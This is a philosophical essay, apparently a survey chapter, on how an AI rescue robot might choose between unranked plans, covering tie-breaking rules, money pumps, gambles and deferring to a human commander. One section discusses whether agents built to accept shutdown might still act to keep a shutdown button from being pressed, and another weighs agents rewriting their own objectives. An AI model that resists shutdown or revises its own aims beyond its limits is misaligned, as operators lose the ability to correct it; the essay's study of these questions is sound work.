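Agents must do more work to find E-admissible options than maximal ones. An ensemble with one model at each end of the range is enough to find the maximal plans but can miss an E-admissible one. For example, a plan at (0.62, 0.62) is worse than B at 0.4 and worse than A at 0.6, but it is the best of the three at 0.5.

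### Ways of settling on one plan

If the available plans are A, B, C and D, Levi's rule leaves A and B, and the team can carry out only one. The simplest method is to draw lots. It is fast, takes little effort and is perhaps fairer too, as Wang notes. Plan A favours the victims and plan B the rescuers, so a fair coin gives each group the same chance of getting the plan that favours it. The robot must first work out which plans are E-admissible, or it could draw C. But nothing about the plans explains the result, so the commander can't give the crew a reason for sending them in under A.

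A fire service could also set a default, such as taking the slower and more careful plan. The crew would know what to expect and the robot could act at once. But the default always favours the same group, and people may follow it out of habit even if no one has judged it acceptable. Waiting is an especially tempting default. Cailloux and Destercke mention a proposal to take it as a sign that someone cannot rank the options if she will pay a small price to postpone the decision. Postponing makes sense if she might learn something or form a preference in the meantime, but a crew at a burning building rarely has time to wait.

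An agent could break the deadlock with a further criterion, such as which plan uses less water. Chang objects to this in *Hard Choices*, using Raz's example of someone who finds a pear and a banana incomparable but wants the pear. Raz thinks that wanting the pear can make it rational to choose it. Chang replies that if the want was relevant, the comparison should already have included it, and using it again counts it twice. If it was not relevant, using it replaces the original choice with a different one.

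The team could coherently answer that water is too minor to trade against lives but still matters when nothing else settles the choice. It can then use water to choose between the plans, as long as it doesn't claim that the plan using less water is better overall. Even A+ isn't better than B, so saving some water can hardly make A better than B.

An agent could also break ties by comparing how much of the permissible range of weights each plan is best for. *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, 2023) proposes measures of this kind for uncertain probabilities. Such a measure would not separate A from B, but it would favour A+ over B. It is hard to see why a plan's share of the range should matter if every weight in it is equally acceptable.

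A cautious team might instead use the worst-case rule from robust optimisation. D's worst score is 0.57, just above the 0.56 of A and B, so the rule selects D, the only one of the three that is never best. D also never falls more than 0.07 short of the best plan, while A and B can each fall short by 0.08. But both advantages are only 0.01, and D scores at least 0.03 below the best plan at every permissible weight.

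The worst-case rule also compares scores across different weights, and a score of 0.56 may not mean the same at one weight as at another. Doubling every score calculated with a weight above 0.5 would leave the ranking at each weight unchanged, but it would raise B's worst score to 0.60, and the rule would select B instead of D. Maximality and E-admissibility avoid this problem because they compare plans only at the same weight. The problem does not arise in the example from Schervish and colleagues, because only the probabilities vary and the payoffs stay on one scale.

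Levi applies E-admissibility first, then applies other considerations, such as his security index, only to the options that pass. If the team uses the worst-case rule this way, D is already out and A and B tie. The rule would still favour A+ over B, but that is harmless when the team is only choosing between two permitted plans and not testing whether they are ranked.

### Is it acceptable to pick?

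*Picking* means taking one of several permitted options without a reason to prefer it. Chang accepts that a rational agent may pick between equally good options. If options are incomparable, she thinks people can only "plump" for one, which is also arbitrary but is not an exercise of reason. When options are on a par, as she believes they are in choices between careers, she thinks flipping a coin is "intrinsically irrational".

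Chang (2024), in *Human in the Loop!*, applies this view to machines. She argues that the relation between the options always permits a machine to flip a coin when it faces uncertainty, incomparability or vagueness, but never when the options are on a par. Outside reasons, such as saving time, can still justify a coin toss. On Chang's view, a commander with thirty seconds to decide could therefore toss a coin because she lacks time. If the commander had an hour, Chang would object to the coin, while someone who thinks the options are unranked because "better" is vague would not.

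Chang thinks the commander should commit herself to one of the plans. Most reasons are *given*, meaning they come from facts outside the chooser's will, and given reasons can leave two options on a par. The chooser can then create a new reason by putting her will behind some feature of an option. For example, a graduate might commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy, and the new reason may make philosophy the career she has most reason to choose. Unlike a promise, a commitment doesn't need anyone else's acceptance, and she can undo it later. Commitment creates reasons only when the given reasons don't settle the choice, so a person can't create a reason to commit murder this way.

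Chang's main argument that people have this power appeals to freedom. If all reasons came from outside us, being rational would only mean finding out what they require and complying. Readers who don't mind that picture of rationality will find the argument less persuasive. They may also wonder how a commander who commits to saving the victims differs from one who just declares that *w* is 0.55, which Chang says would settle nothing. Her answer has to be that a commitment involves the chooser's will in a way that a ruling about weights does not.

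Chang also says that a person may *drift*, which means choosing without committing to an option. Someone who goes to law school because it is the easiest path is drifting, and Chang counts this as rational because it goes against none of the person's given reasons. Flipping a coin doesn't seem to go against them either, so it is hard to see why it would be irrational, unless the mistake is to treat the options as interchangeable. A robot that follows a default is doing something close to drifting, so even on Chang's view defaults may be easier to defend than coin flips.

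On Sen's view, an agent may choose any maximal option. Chang reads Raz as also permitting either A or B, because a choice needs only a reason in its favour and no conclusive reason against it, and both options meet that standard. Chang replies that an option can be "not worse" merely because the comparison failed, which is no basis for a rational choice. Her reply matters only if the options are incomparable, and she thinks that in most hard choices they are comparable.

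Wang takes a position between these views. It seems entirely appropriate to toss a coin to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona, but not to decide whether to leave one's mother and join the Free French. Wang counts Chang, and Tenenbaum in *The Hardness of the Practical Might* (2024), as agreeing that people should not settle every such choice arbitrarily.

The distinction between trivial and grave choices is plausible, but high stakes may be the wrong explanation for it. High stakes are a good reason to deliberate for longer, but it is less clear why they should rule out flipping a coin once deliberation has produced no preference. People in the kidney experiments were willing to flip a coin between two patients even though the stakes were very high, although some of the patients may have seemed equal to them rather than unranked. Flipping a coin seems wrong in the student's case, perhaps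 because he is also deciding what kind of person to be. The commander's choice is mainly about other people, and drawing lots gives both groups a chance.

### The Resolution Problem

Picking an option does not give the chooser a preference for it. Wang uses the word *resolution* only for deliberation that creates a preference without any new information about the options. People seem able to do this. Sartre's student, for example, might have thought about his life until joining the Free French mattered more to him, and Wang would say that he had remade himself. The *Resolution Problem* is that an AI agent probably cannot do the same, even if it can tell that its options are unranked.

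Wang (2024), in *An internalist approach to hard choices*, explains hard choices in terms of desire. On an internalist view, a person's reasons depend on what she wants. If she has no more reason to take one option than the other, deliberation can give her more reason to take one only by making her want it more. Chang's rival account holds that the will creates the reason. A robot would therefore need a will to gain such a reason on Chang's account, and something like a change in its objectives on Wang's.

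Engineers could easily make the rescue robot produce a ranking by turning off its ensemble, or by having it narrow the range of weights at random until A or B wins across the whole range. Wang doesn't count either as resolution, because the preference has to come from deliberation in which the agent itself changes. Some AI systems modify their own reward models to a limited extent, but under learning rules that people designed for their own purposes. Wang treats this limit as a fact about current technology and doesn't offer a proof that machines can't go further.

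This makes the problem partly about authority. Wang accepts that upbringing and circumstances shape human deliberation too, but people do not usually revise their aims in the service of a designer. A language model can already set out the case for each plan and end by recommending one that it did not recommend at the start. More elaborate reasoning would not satisfy Wang as long as the aims behind it remained the developer's. Developers have good reasons to keep control of those aims, so the obstacle may last even if the technology improves.

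Wang thinks an agent that has identified an unranked pair of options can hand the choice to a human, pick arbitrarily, or resolve the choice itself. Chang wants the machine to stop and wait for human input. Wang objects that this would defeat the purpose of many agents, such as self-driving cars, which would keep returning control to their passengers. Picking arbitrarily avoids the delay but may be inappropriate when the choice is serious. If neither handing over nor picking is suitable, there is some reason to want an agent that can resolve the choice itself.

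There are several arguments against building such an agent. To resolve hard choices, it must be able to change its own objectives, and it might change them in ways that harm people. Wang points out that it would only need to revise them within limits, but doubts that the line between limited and unlimited revision would be easy to draw. Some trade-offs between values may also be ones that only humans should make, however capable the agent is. People already struggle to explain what AI systems do, and this would get harder if the systems' objectives kept changing.

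On the other side, Wang thinks resolution might make agents more trustworthy and easier to align with several values at once. Picking may also weaken an agent's accountability for the result, though this matters only if AI agents can be accountable, which Wang notes most philosophers doubt. Wang gives no overall verdict. For the rescue robot, the case against resolution seems stronger. The robot already has two acceptable plans with *w* anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and if it could revise its own weights, it might move outside that range. At most, it would gain a preference between two plans that the team may take anyway.

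### Could a robot commit to a plan?

Laitinen and Sahlgren (2022), in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, argue that robots cannot use Chang's solution. Committing to an option requires *normative power*, the ability to create reasons or duties by an act of will, as people do when they make promises and contracts. Robots lack the relevant kind of will and have no personal authority for others to respect. A robot may carry out plan A, but this gives nobody a new reason to favour A.

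Laitinen and Sahlgren raise three objections to having the designers commit on the robot's behalf. One is that a robot that always takes A over B would no longer recognise the choice as hard. Another is that the commitment would only move the difficulty elsewhere. Suppose the designers narrow the permissible weights to the range from 0.52 to 0.6. A now beats B throughout the range, scoring 0.608 against 0.592 even at the lower end. But a slightly better version of B, at (0.42, 0.82), beats A at the lower end, by 0.612 to 0.608, and loses at the upper end, by 0.58 to 0.64, so the two are unranked. The designers could prevent this by fixing a single weight, but the robot would then be using scalarisation again.

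Their remaining objection is that designers may not have the standing to commit anyone to an option. Only the chair can run a meeting, and nobody can make its decisions in advance. Someone who builds a faulty voting machine can affect the result but doesn't have the voters' authority to decide it. Users have a better claim to decide, but if the robot is really autonomous, its choices are not the users' own. To make the choices themselves, users would have to decide each case as it arose, for instance by having a delivery robot stop and phone them.

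The objection about recognising hard choices is the easiest to meet. A robot can record that A and B are unranked before applying a rule set in advance, without treating the rule as proof that one plan is better. The objection about standing is strong against a software company but weaker against a fire service, which has authority over how its crews work. It can order them to take the more careful plan in such cases. That order would not be a commitment in Chang's sense, since nobody would be putting their will behind this particular rescue, but a permitted choice may not require a commitment. Laitinen and Sahlgren end by asking whether a robot could treat all the options in a hard choice as good enough and flip a coin, an idea they think deserves a closer look.

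## Does the answer change with repeated choices or uncertain outcomes?

A robot can safely take either of two unranked plans if it chooses only once and the outcomes are certain. A series of such choices, each permitted on its own, can leave it worse off than when it started. When outcomes are uncertain, it may have to rank gambles whose possible outcomes it can't rank. Both problems call for extra rules, and some of the most plausible rules conflict.

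### The money pump

Suppose the robot has prepared A+, the slightly better version of plan A, at (0.82, 0.42). It gets an offer to switch to B, at (0.4, 0.8), and later an offer to switch from B to A, at (0.8, 0.4). B is unranked against both A+ and A, so the robot may accept both offers. It then ends up with A, which is worse than A+ on both criteria.

Decision theorists call this kind of sequence a *money pump*, because a trader could charge for some of the swaps. Bales, Cohen and Handfield describe a circular one in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*. An agent swaps A for B, pays ten cents to trade B for a slightly better B+, swaps B+ for A and starts again, ten cents poorer each time.

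The losses can also add up when switching is free. A robot could move from a plan that scores (0.8, 0.4) on two criteria to one that scores (0.33, 0.73), then to (0.66, 0.26), (0.19, 0.59) and finally (0.52, 0.12). Each new plan is unranked against the one before it, but the last scores 0.28 less than the first on both criteria.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley defends a simple remedy, the *Caprice Rule*, which forbids choosing an option if you prefer one you turned down earlier. The robot may still swap A+ for B, because B isn't worse than A+. But it can't then swap B for A, because A is worse than A+, which it has already turned down. It finishes with A+ or B, and neither is worse than what it had at the start.

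The rule depends on remembering which plans were rejected, and a team can easily lose track. If the commander turns down A+ and the robot isn't told, the robot may unknowingly break the rule by accepting A. The team therefore needs a shared record of rejected plans that every member can see, including anyone who joins halfway through.

The rule also depends only on past choices. Suppose the robot gives up A+ for B, then finds B's stairwell blocked and has only A left. The rule now forbids A, the only plan the robot can still carry out. If the robot knew about the stairwell beforehand, its mistake was giving up A+, which it could have avoided only by planning ahead.

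### Planning the whole sequence

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) adds foresight by applying a rule to whole sequences of choices. The rule builds on *strong maximality*, from *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley, 2015). Under strong maximality, an agent first removes every option to which it strictly prefers another. It then removes any remaining option it considers exactly as good as a removed one, and repeats this step until it can remove no more.

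Petersen's version is *dynamic strong maximality*, or DSM. An agent may follow a sequence of choices if the sequence meets two conditions:

- (a) It is strongly maximal among the sequences still open to the agent.
- (b) At no earlier point was it strictly worse than another sequence that was acceptable then.

In the money pump, the robot can keep A+, switch to B and stay there, or switch to B and then to A. It rules out the last sequence at the start because that sequence ends in A, which is worse than A+. It may follow either of the others. If it switches to B, only A and B remain open, and both meet condition (a). But A fails condition (b) because the robot could have kept A+, so it stays with B.

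Petersen distinguishes two kinds of money pump. In a *forcing* pump, the agent's preferences compel it to accept a sure loss, while in a non-forcing pump, like the robot's, they only permit it to. An agent that is safe from both is *invulnerable*. The theorems assume that the agent's preferences never form a cycle that includes a strict preference, and the rescue scores meet this condition. An agent with such preferences can avoid forcing pumps with strong maximality alone, even if it never looks ahead, but it needs DSM to avoid non-forcing pumps as well.

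The guarantee holds for three standard ways of making a series of choices. A *naive* agent chooses the sequence that looks acceptable now and reconsiders at every step. A *sophisticated* agent predicts its own later choices and works backwards from them. A *resolute* agent picks a sequence and sticks to it. The results also cover uncertainty, although the theorem for naive agents requires that an event's probability not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

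These results show that an agent can avoid sure losses without having complete preferences. Its designer does lose the convenience of treating each choice separately, because the robot must record its past options and search through its future ones. In a burning building, it will have time to search only a few steps ahead.

### Do the preferences stay incomplete?

The AI safety researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that agents that leave some outcomes unranked will in effect come to rank them all. The dispute arose over agents meant to accept shutdown. Thornley proposes to build such agents by leaving certain outcomes unranked.

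Wentworth and Lorell treat the agent as a committee. Each member has a complete ranking, and the committee changes course only if no member objects. Suppose one member weights survival at 0.4 and the other at 0.6, and the team faces two fires. At the first, the default is A and the robot can switch to B+, a slightly better version of B at (0.42, 0.82). At the second, the default is B and the robot can switch to A+. If scores add up across fires, the four possible sequences score as follows.

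| First fire | Second fire | Total at 0.4 | Total at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| A | A+ | 1.14 | 1.30 |
| B+ | B | 1.30 | 1.14 |
| B+ | A+ | 1.24 | 1.24 |

The 0.6 member objects to the first switch and the 0.4 member objects to the second, so a committee that votes on one fire at a time keeps both defaults. But each member would gain 0.04 if the robot made both switches, so they have a reason to agree in advance to drop one objection each. An agent that kept such agreements would act as though it preferred B+ to A and A+ to B. With enough of them, it would behave like an agent with complete preferences.

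Thornley's first reply is the Caprice Rule. If an agent can avoid sure losses by following this rule, the threat of those losses gives it no reason to complete its preferences. The reply works for the two fires only if the rule covers whole sequences of choices. A robot that compared plans one fire at a time could keep A and then keep B without ever choosing something worse than a plan it had turned down.

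Petersen replies that an agent following DSM has nothing to gain from the committee's deal. The agent already rules out keeping both defaults, because making both switches is better at every weight. It still permits the other three sequences, so it has not settled on a complete ranking.

However, the early choice narrows the later one. If the robot keeps A at the first fire, it must take A+ at the second, although A+ and B are unranked. It then acts as it would with a fixed weight above 0.525. Petersen denies that this reveals a preference, and gives the example of a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it may still go to the water next time.

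Wentworth objected, in a comment on the post, that this only moves the completion of preferences to the beginning. The agent picks a sequence and from then on acts as if it had complete preferences that favour that sequence. If the sequence involves keeping a shutdown button from being pressed, it doesn't help the operators that another sequence was also permitted. Petersen agreed that having several permitted options isn't enough to make an agent accept shutdown. Thornley's proposal also requires, roughly, that the agent not mind how probability is divided between the outcomes it leaves unranked. Such an agent has no reason to give anything up to make one of those outcomes more likely.

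Petersen seems right about what the agent prefers, and Wentworth about what its operators need to know. DSM alone doesn't guarantee that the robot will comply if a commander tries to pull it off plan B after it has started. Designers who want a robot that is easy to redirect have to build that in separately.

Choices that the agent didn't foresee can narrow its options further. Suppose the robot gives up A+ for B, expecting no further choices, and then learns that it could switch to A. Under an extended version of DSM, it should stay with B, because it knows that it could have had A+, which is better than A. Petersen proves that this narrowing has a limit if the options fall into separate classes, where any two options in the same class are ranked or tied and any two from different classes are unranked. The agent can then always choose freely among at least as many options as there are classes.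 The rescue plans don't fit this pattern. Plan C, at (0.5, 0.5), is worse than both A and B, so it would have to share a class with each of them, but A and B can't be in the same class because they are unranked. The limit may still hold for such plans, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

### Hare's boxes

Uncertainty creates difficulties even in a single choice. *Take the sugar* (Hare, 2010) describes a case in which a coin toss determines which of two closed boxes holds item A and which holds item B. A dollar is then added to the right-hand box, and you may take one box. You have no preference between A and B, and adding a dollar to either item wouldn't change that. Do you have to take the box with the dollar?

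In the rescue team's version, the boxes hold the equipment for plans A and B, and the bonus is an extra air cylinder that raises either plan's score by 0.02 on both criteria.

| Coin | Right box | Left box |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | A+ | B |
| Tails | B+ | A |

There are two main arguments that the team must take the right box. The first is that the cylinder is a reason to take it, and nothing the team knows is a reason to take the left one. The second compares the case with a simpler one, in which a single closed box is equally likely to hold A or B, and the team can take it with or without the cylinder. The team should obviously take the cylinder. In both cases, taking the cylinder gives an even chance of A+ or B+, and leaving it gives an even chance of A or B. So if only these chances matter, the team must take the right box in the original case too.

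On the other side, the team knows that if it opened the boxes, it would find two unranked options either way. After heads, it would be choosing between A+ and B, and after tails, between B+ and A. A fully informed team could therefore take the left box in both cases, which suggests that an uninformed team doesn't have to take the right one.

Bales and colleagues turn this thought into a principle, *Competitiveness*, under which an action is permissible if, however the world turns out, its result is no worse than that of any alternative. Both boxes pass. To answer the argument from reasons, they describe a charity that puts a voucher for a suit shop in one box and a voucher for a casual-wear shop in the other, using a coin toss to decide which goes where. The charity adds a dollar to the right box and, if the coin landed heads, a suit to each box. You would love to have a suit together with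 the casual voucher, which is in the left box on heads, so you should take the left box. But if you list the chances of getting a suit, a dollar and each voucher separately, the boxes differ only in the dollar, which favours the right one.

The example shows that reasons don't always add up item by item, because the suit is worth much more with one voucher than with the other. It doesn't settle the rescue case, where the cylinder adds the same amount to either plan.

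### Ranking gambles with a set of weights

The usual way to rank gambles with incomplete preferences is to use a set of utility functions, one for each acceptable way of valuing the outcomes. In the rescue example, each permissible weight supplies one function. For a gamble with possible outcomes *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the expected score at weight *w* is

*p*₁ × score of *x*₁ at *w* + *p*₂ × score of *x*₂ at *w* + …

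One gamble is at least as good as another if its expected score is at least as high at every permissible weight. At every weight from 0.4 to 0.6, the left box has an expected score of 0.60 and the right box has 0.62. The right box is therefore better, even though the two boxes' contents are unranked whichever way the coin lands.

Hare leans towards a closely related theory, *prospectism*, which permits any action that has the highest expected utility on at least one coherent way of completing the agent's preferences. The left box never has the highest expected utility, so prospectism rules it out. Bales and colleagues object that this result depends on the coin being fair. If A goes into the right box with a probability of only 1/6, prospectism permits either box, although in the single-box case the team should take the cylinder whatever the odds.

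The objection is weaker when the range of weights is narrow. For the rescue plans, the right box is better at every weight as long as the chance that it holds A is between 3/8 and 5/8. If the chance is outside those limits, the choice of box makes one of the plans much more likely, and the 0.02 bonus is too small to make the right box better at every weight.

Hare also describes *deferentialism*, a theory that permits taking the left box. It lets the agent use a different weight for each way the coin might land. If the agent uses a weight of 0.4 for heads, B scores 0.64 and A+ scores 0.58. If it uses a weight of 0.6 for tails, A scores 0.64 and B+ scores 0.58. The left box then has an expected score of 0.64 and the right box 0.58, so the team may take the left.

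A serious drawback of this freedom is that a team may refuse a gamble that would raise average survival, even when it involves no trade-off between victims and rescuers. For example, a gamble might leave rescuer safety unchanged and give an even chance of raising victim survival by 0.14 or lowering it by 0.10. A team that cares only about average survival should accept. But if the team gives the gain a weight of 0.4 and the loss a weight of 0.6, the gain counts for 0.056 and the loss for 0.060, so it may refuse. Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, shows that with an unlimited range of weights, deferentialism even lets someone turn down a coin toss that wins a hundred matchsticks or loses one.

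### Negative Dominance

Taking the right box seems reasonable partly because its prizes, A+ and B+, are better than the left box's, A and B, although each turns up on the opposite side of the coin from the prize it improves on. But sometimes a gamble scores higher under a set of weights even when none of its prizes is better than the alternative. For example, Plan D, at (0.57, 0.57), is unranked against both A and B but loses to a coin toss between them.

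This violates Negative Dominance, a principle that Lederman introduced in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023). Under this principle, one lottery is strictly preferred to another only if some possible outcome of the first is strictly preferred to some possible outcome of the second. The reasoning is that a lottery always ends in one of its outcomes. The crew will carry out A or B, and it prefers neither to D, so it is hard to see why it should prefer the coin toss to D.

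Lederman proves that Negative Dominance conflicts with *Independence*, a standard axiom of expected utility theory. Under Independence, mixing the same third lottery into two others in the same proportion should not change how they compare. Formally, for any lotteries *f*, *g* and *h*, and any probability *p* above 0, *f* is at least as good as *g* if and only if a *p* chance of *f*, with *h* otherwise, is at least as good as a *p* chance of *g*, with *h* otherwise.

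Lederman's character Mira, who collects matchsticks and marbles, makes the proof easiest to follow. She always wants more of each, but she has no preference between keeping what she has and trading two of either for four of the other. The pair (4, −2) means gaining four matchsticks and losing two marbles. When a gamble changes only one collection, Mira values it at its average outcome.

1. An even chance of (4, 0) or (−4, 0) averages nothing, so Mira is indifferent between it and what she has. The same is true of an even chance of (0, 4) or (0, −4).
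2. By Independence, she is also indifferent between what she has and an equal mixture of those gambles, which gives a one-in-four chance each of (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4).
3. Improve two of the prizes, from (−4, 0) to (−4, 4) and from (0, −4) to (4, −4). She must prefer the improved gamble to what she has.
4. Two of its prizes, (−4, 4) and (0, 4), differ only in matchsticks and average (−2, 4). The other two, (4, 0) and (4, −4), differ only in marbles and average (4, −2). By Independence, she is indifferent between the improved gamble and a coin toss between (−2, 4) and (4, −2).
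5. So she must prefer that coin toss to what she has, although she prefers neither of its prizes. This contradicts Negative Dominance.

The conflict needs a rich enough range of outcomes. In the main theorem, every pair of numbers is a possible outcome, and two outcomes can each be unranked against a third even though a point between them is better than the third. This holds for A and B against D, because their midpoint, (0.6, 0.6), is better than D. Mira's figures don't carry over directly, since someone with weights between 0.4 and 0.6 would gladly accept either of her trades. But a team that uses expected scores faces the conflict as soon as it compares D with the coin toss.

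Lederman also shows that the conflict remains even if Mira doesn't value each gamble at its exact average, for example because she is averse to risk when only one collection is at stake, or because each extra marble means less to her than the last.

These principles cannot all be kept. A designer who ranks gambles by expected score at every permissible weight keeps Independence and gives up Negative Dominance. This leads to a pattern of choice that Lederman finds bizarre. The robot has no preference among A, B and D, but it must choose a coin toss between A and B over D, even though it does not value coin tosses in themselves. Levi's rule makes this less strange because it excludes D, which is not best at any permissible weight, from the three-way choice. But Lederman doubts that rule, because it seems odd to forbid D when A and B are both available if D is permitted against each alone.

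The alternative is to keep Negative Dominance and drop Independence. Lederman proves that a fairly strong theory of this kind is consistent, at least when every trade-off between the two criteria leaves the options unranked. The theory values a lottery at its average only if all its prizes are ranked or tied against each other. Mira would therefore accept an even chance of (4, 4) or (−2, −2), but she would not have to accept an even chance of (4, −2) or (−2, 4), which has the same average. Lederman thinks the lack of an explanation for why Independence fails in these cases is a serious gap, and is undecided between the two approaches.

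### Stochastic dominance

Lederman's theory still requires the team to take the right-hand box, because it includes *Stochastic Dominance*. This principle requires an agent to prefer a gamble that stochastically dominates another. One gamble stochastically dominates another if both can be divided into equally likely parts and paired so that the first gamble's result is at least as good in every pair and better in at least one. In Hare's case, A+ pairs with A and B+ pairs with B, so the right-hand box dominates the left.

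The more familiar definition of dominance compares, for each outcome, how likely the two gambles are to produce something at least as good. It can give the wrong answer when some outcomes are unranked, so a programmer who copied it from a textbook would build in the error. Lederman gives an example from Jeffrey Sanford Russell. One gamble has a slightly better than two-thirds chance of (2, 2) and otherwise gives (0, 0). The other is equally likely to give (2, 0), (0, 2) or (2, 2). On the familiar definition the first gamble dominates, although it has nearly a one-third chance of a result worse than any the second can give.

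Competitiveness permits the left box, so it conflicts with Stochastic Dominance. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, side with Stochastic Dominance and first address the argument from full information. They imagine a choice between a bonus if a coin lands heads and the same bonus if it lands tails. You know that you won't be indifferent once you see the coin, but you should be indifferent now. So you can't adopt every attitude you know you would have with full information. Defenders of Competitiveness would have to explain why a lack of preference is an exception.

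Their positive argument starts from cases where every option is ranked. N is a botched entry, at (0.2, 0.2), which is worse than A and B on both criteria. Nobody should care whether a fair coin gives A on heads and N on tails or the other way round, and the same is true of B and N. Francis and Gustafsson show that it must then also be true of A and B. Their argument uses four gambles that depend on three equally likely events.

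| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | A | B | N |
| G2 | N | B | A |
| G3 | B | N | A |
| G4 | B | A | N |

Each gamble differs from the one above it only in that N has swapped places with A or B, so the remaining event gives the same result in both. Under the *Sure-Thing Principle*, the team ignores any event in which two gambles give the same result, so the team must be indifferent at every step. By transitivity, it is indifferent between G1 and G4. Both give N in event 3, so the team can ignore that event too. It must then be indifferent between a gamble that gives A in event 1 and B in event 2 and one that gives B in event 1 and A in event 2.

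In Hare's case, this means that the team should not care if somebody secretly switches the contents of the left box, so that it holds A on heads and B on tails. After the switch, the right box is better whichever way the coin lands, because it holds A+ when the left box holds A, and B+ when the left box holds B. The right box must therefore have been better before the switch too.

This is a persuasive reason to drop Competitiveness, and a designer loses little by doing so. A supporter of Competitiveness would have to reject either the Sure-Thing Principle or the harmless-looking swaps with N. But the Sure-Thing Principle is closely related to Independence, so a designer who has dropped Independence to keep Negative Dominance may be unable to use this argument. Such a designer can still adopt Stochastic Dominance directly, as in Lederman's theory.

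Francis and Gustafsson would reject Negative Dominance in any case. They describe a job offer with a choice between two packages. The plain package is $160,000 a year with 35 days' holiday, and the mystery package is an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The mystery package averages $150,000 and 30 days, less of both than the plain package. Someone who values money and holiday at a steady rate would presumably prefer the plain package, even if she wouldn't prefer it to either of the mystery package's outcomes when offered that outcome for certain, and this preference violates Negative Dominance. They think the principle makes people care about which outcomes they prefer overall, in addition to the money and holiday those preferences are based on.

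The example is appealing, but it averages each criterion separately, which Lederman questions in Mira's case. This averaging is easier to defend in a case with two people. In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) suppose that the lives of an artist and a banker are unranked, and compare two lotteries over them. In the first lottery, a coin decides which of two people becomes the artist and which becomes the banker. In the second, both become slightly better-off artists on heads and both become bankers on tails. Each person has a better prospect in the second lottery, so it seems better overall. But every possible outcome for the pair in the second lottery is unranked against every possible outcome in the first, so Negative Dominance implies that the second lottery isn't better.

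Tarsney and colleagues present this mainly as an argument against unranked options. If all lives were ranked or tied, both principles could hold. But they think people who want to keep unranked options would most naturally give up Negative Dominance. That also seems the better choice for a rescue service, because each person it protects has a stake in their own chances.

The possible designs differ in what they tell the robot to do and in which principle they sacrifice.

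| Rule | Hare's boxes | D, or a coin toss between A and B | What the designer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed weight | Right box | Coin toss | Incomplete preferences |
| Expected score at every permissible weight | Right box | Coin toss | Negative Dominance |
| Lederman's alternative theory | Right box | Either | Independence |
| Competitiveness | Either | Either | Stochastic Dominance |

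Repeated choices strengthen the case for using expected scores at every permissible weight. If a service faces two similar fires, taking D at both gives a total of (1.14, 1.14), while taking A at one and B at the other gives (1.2, 1.2), which is better on both criteria and involves no gamble. DSM would therefore forbid taking D both times when the service can plan for the two fires together. This argument assumes that scores at different fires can offset each other, which is reasonable for a crew that attends both but less so for the victims, each of whom is in only one building.

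## When should the agent hand the choice to a human?

A robot that finds plans A and B unranked can draw lots, follow a default, or ask the commander. Ruth Chang thinks it should ask. Under her proposal, the *Parity Model*, a machine decides alone when A is better, B is better, or the two are equal. According to *Oxford professor Ruth Chang discusses AI and human values* (2024), The Dartmouth's report of one of her talks, she wants to add a fourth possible output, in which the machine defers to a person.

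### The Parity Model

Chang would choose carefully where people come into a machine's decisions, and she proposes that they also come in whenever the machine reaches a hard choice. This adds to other ways a person can be involved, which include starting a weapon, aborting its output, setting the weights a program uses, and letting a program learn that person's goals by watching them. Some technologists instead want machines only to inform human decisions and never to make them. Chang rejects this because no government could enforce it worldwide, and because machines already decide what news people see and whether they qualify for a mortgage.

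In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), Chang compares a machine that settles everything to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, city and spouse. Each choice may be a good one, but the child never gets to decide who to become. The comparison is persuasive for careers but less so for a fire commander's decisions, which are mainly about other people. *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* (Kozlovski, 2023) extends the idea to groups, such as a company deciding whether it stands for teamwork or individual efficiency, or a society deciding whether to put its worst-off members first. A fire service could likewise decide how much risk its crews should take for victims, but the service should make that decision, not whoever is on duty.

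*The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, gives recruitment as an example. A program compares candidates on criteria that people give it and flags any hard choice. The hiring committee then works out which values matter most for the job, and its answer shapes both the appointment and how the program decides later cases. In the rescue example, if a commander chose A over B, the robot might raise the lowest permissible weight on survival from 0.4 to just above 0.5. It would then take A over B without asking. This saves time, but it lets one commander settle the question for every later crew. Since Chang thinks people can undo their commitments, the robot would need a way to widen the range of permissible weights again.

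Chang's team had funding for one year and planned only simplified "toy" models, so it is too early to know how often a working system would interrupt people. Bryce Goodman leads a related project to give senior military commanders personalised algorithms that flag hard choices in war games and in the field.

The robot must also work out which plans to send. Laitinen and Sahlgren expect parity to be an extra challenge for robots because it is not transitive. For example, plans A+ and A can each be on a par with B even though A+ is better than A. A robot that chained the two comparisons with B would conclude that A+ and A are also on a par, and would offer the commander all three plans. It should compare every pair and drop A before asking.

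Wang objects that self-driving cars would keep returning control to their passengers. For example, if a car chose its path ten times a second and couldn't rank the options in just 1% of those choices, it would call on the passenger 360 times an hour, and most of the choices would be over before the passenger looked up. These choices also matter morally. Wang cites an argument that the real ethics of self-driving lies in how a car spreads risk over ordinary driving.

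Wang's example of donor livers suggests a way around this. When a liver becomes available, a fixed rule ranks the patients, for instance by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance. Policymakers make the hard choice, which rule to use, before any liver is available. People could likewise choose a car's weights in advance. This works best for decisions that recur in similar form, and less well for a rescue unlike any the service has planned for.

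### The assistance game

Chang wants machines to ask because people can commit to an option. A machine might also ask simply because a person knows what she wants and the machine doesn't. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues captured this reason in the *assistance game*, which Benavoli and colleagues rework as a game of private information. The robot's only aim is to satisfy the human's preferences, but it has to learn them from her choices. The game has five steps:

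1. Chance fixes the human's utility function, ν, and the random noise that may distort her choices.
2. She sends the robot a message, which is a set of her choices between options.
3. The robot estimates ν from the message and finds an action *x* that might improve on the status quo, *o*.
4. The robot carries out *x*, does nothing, or defers to her.
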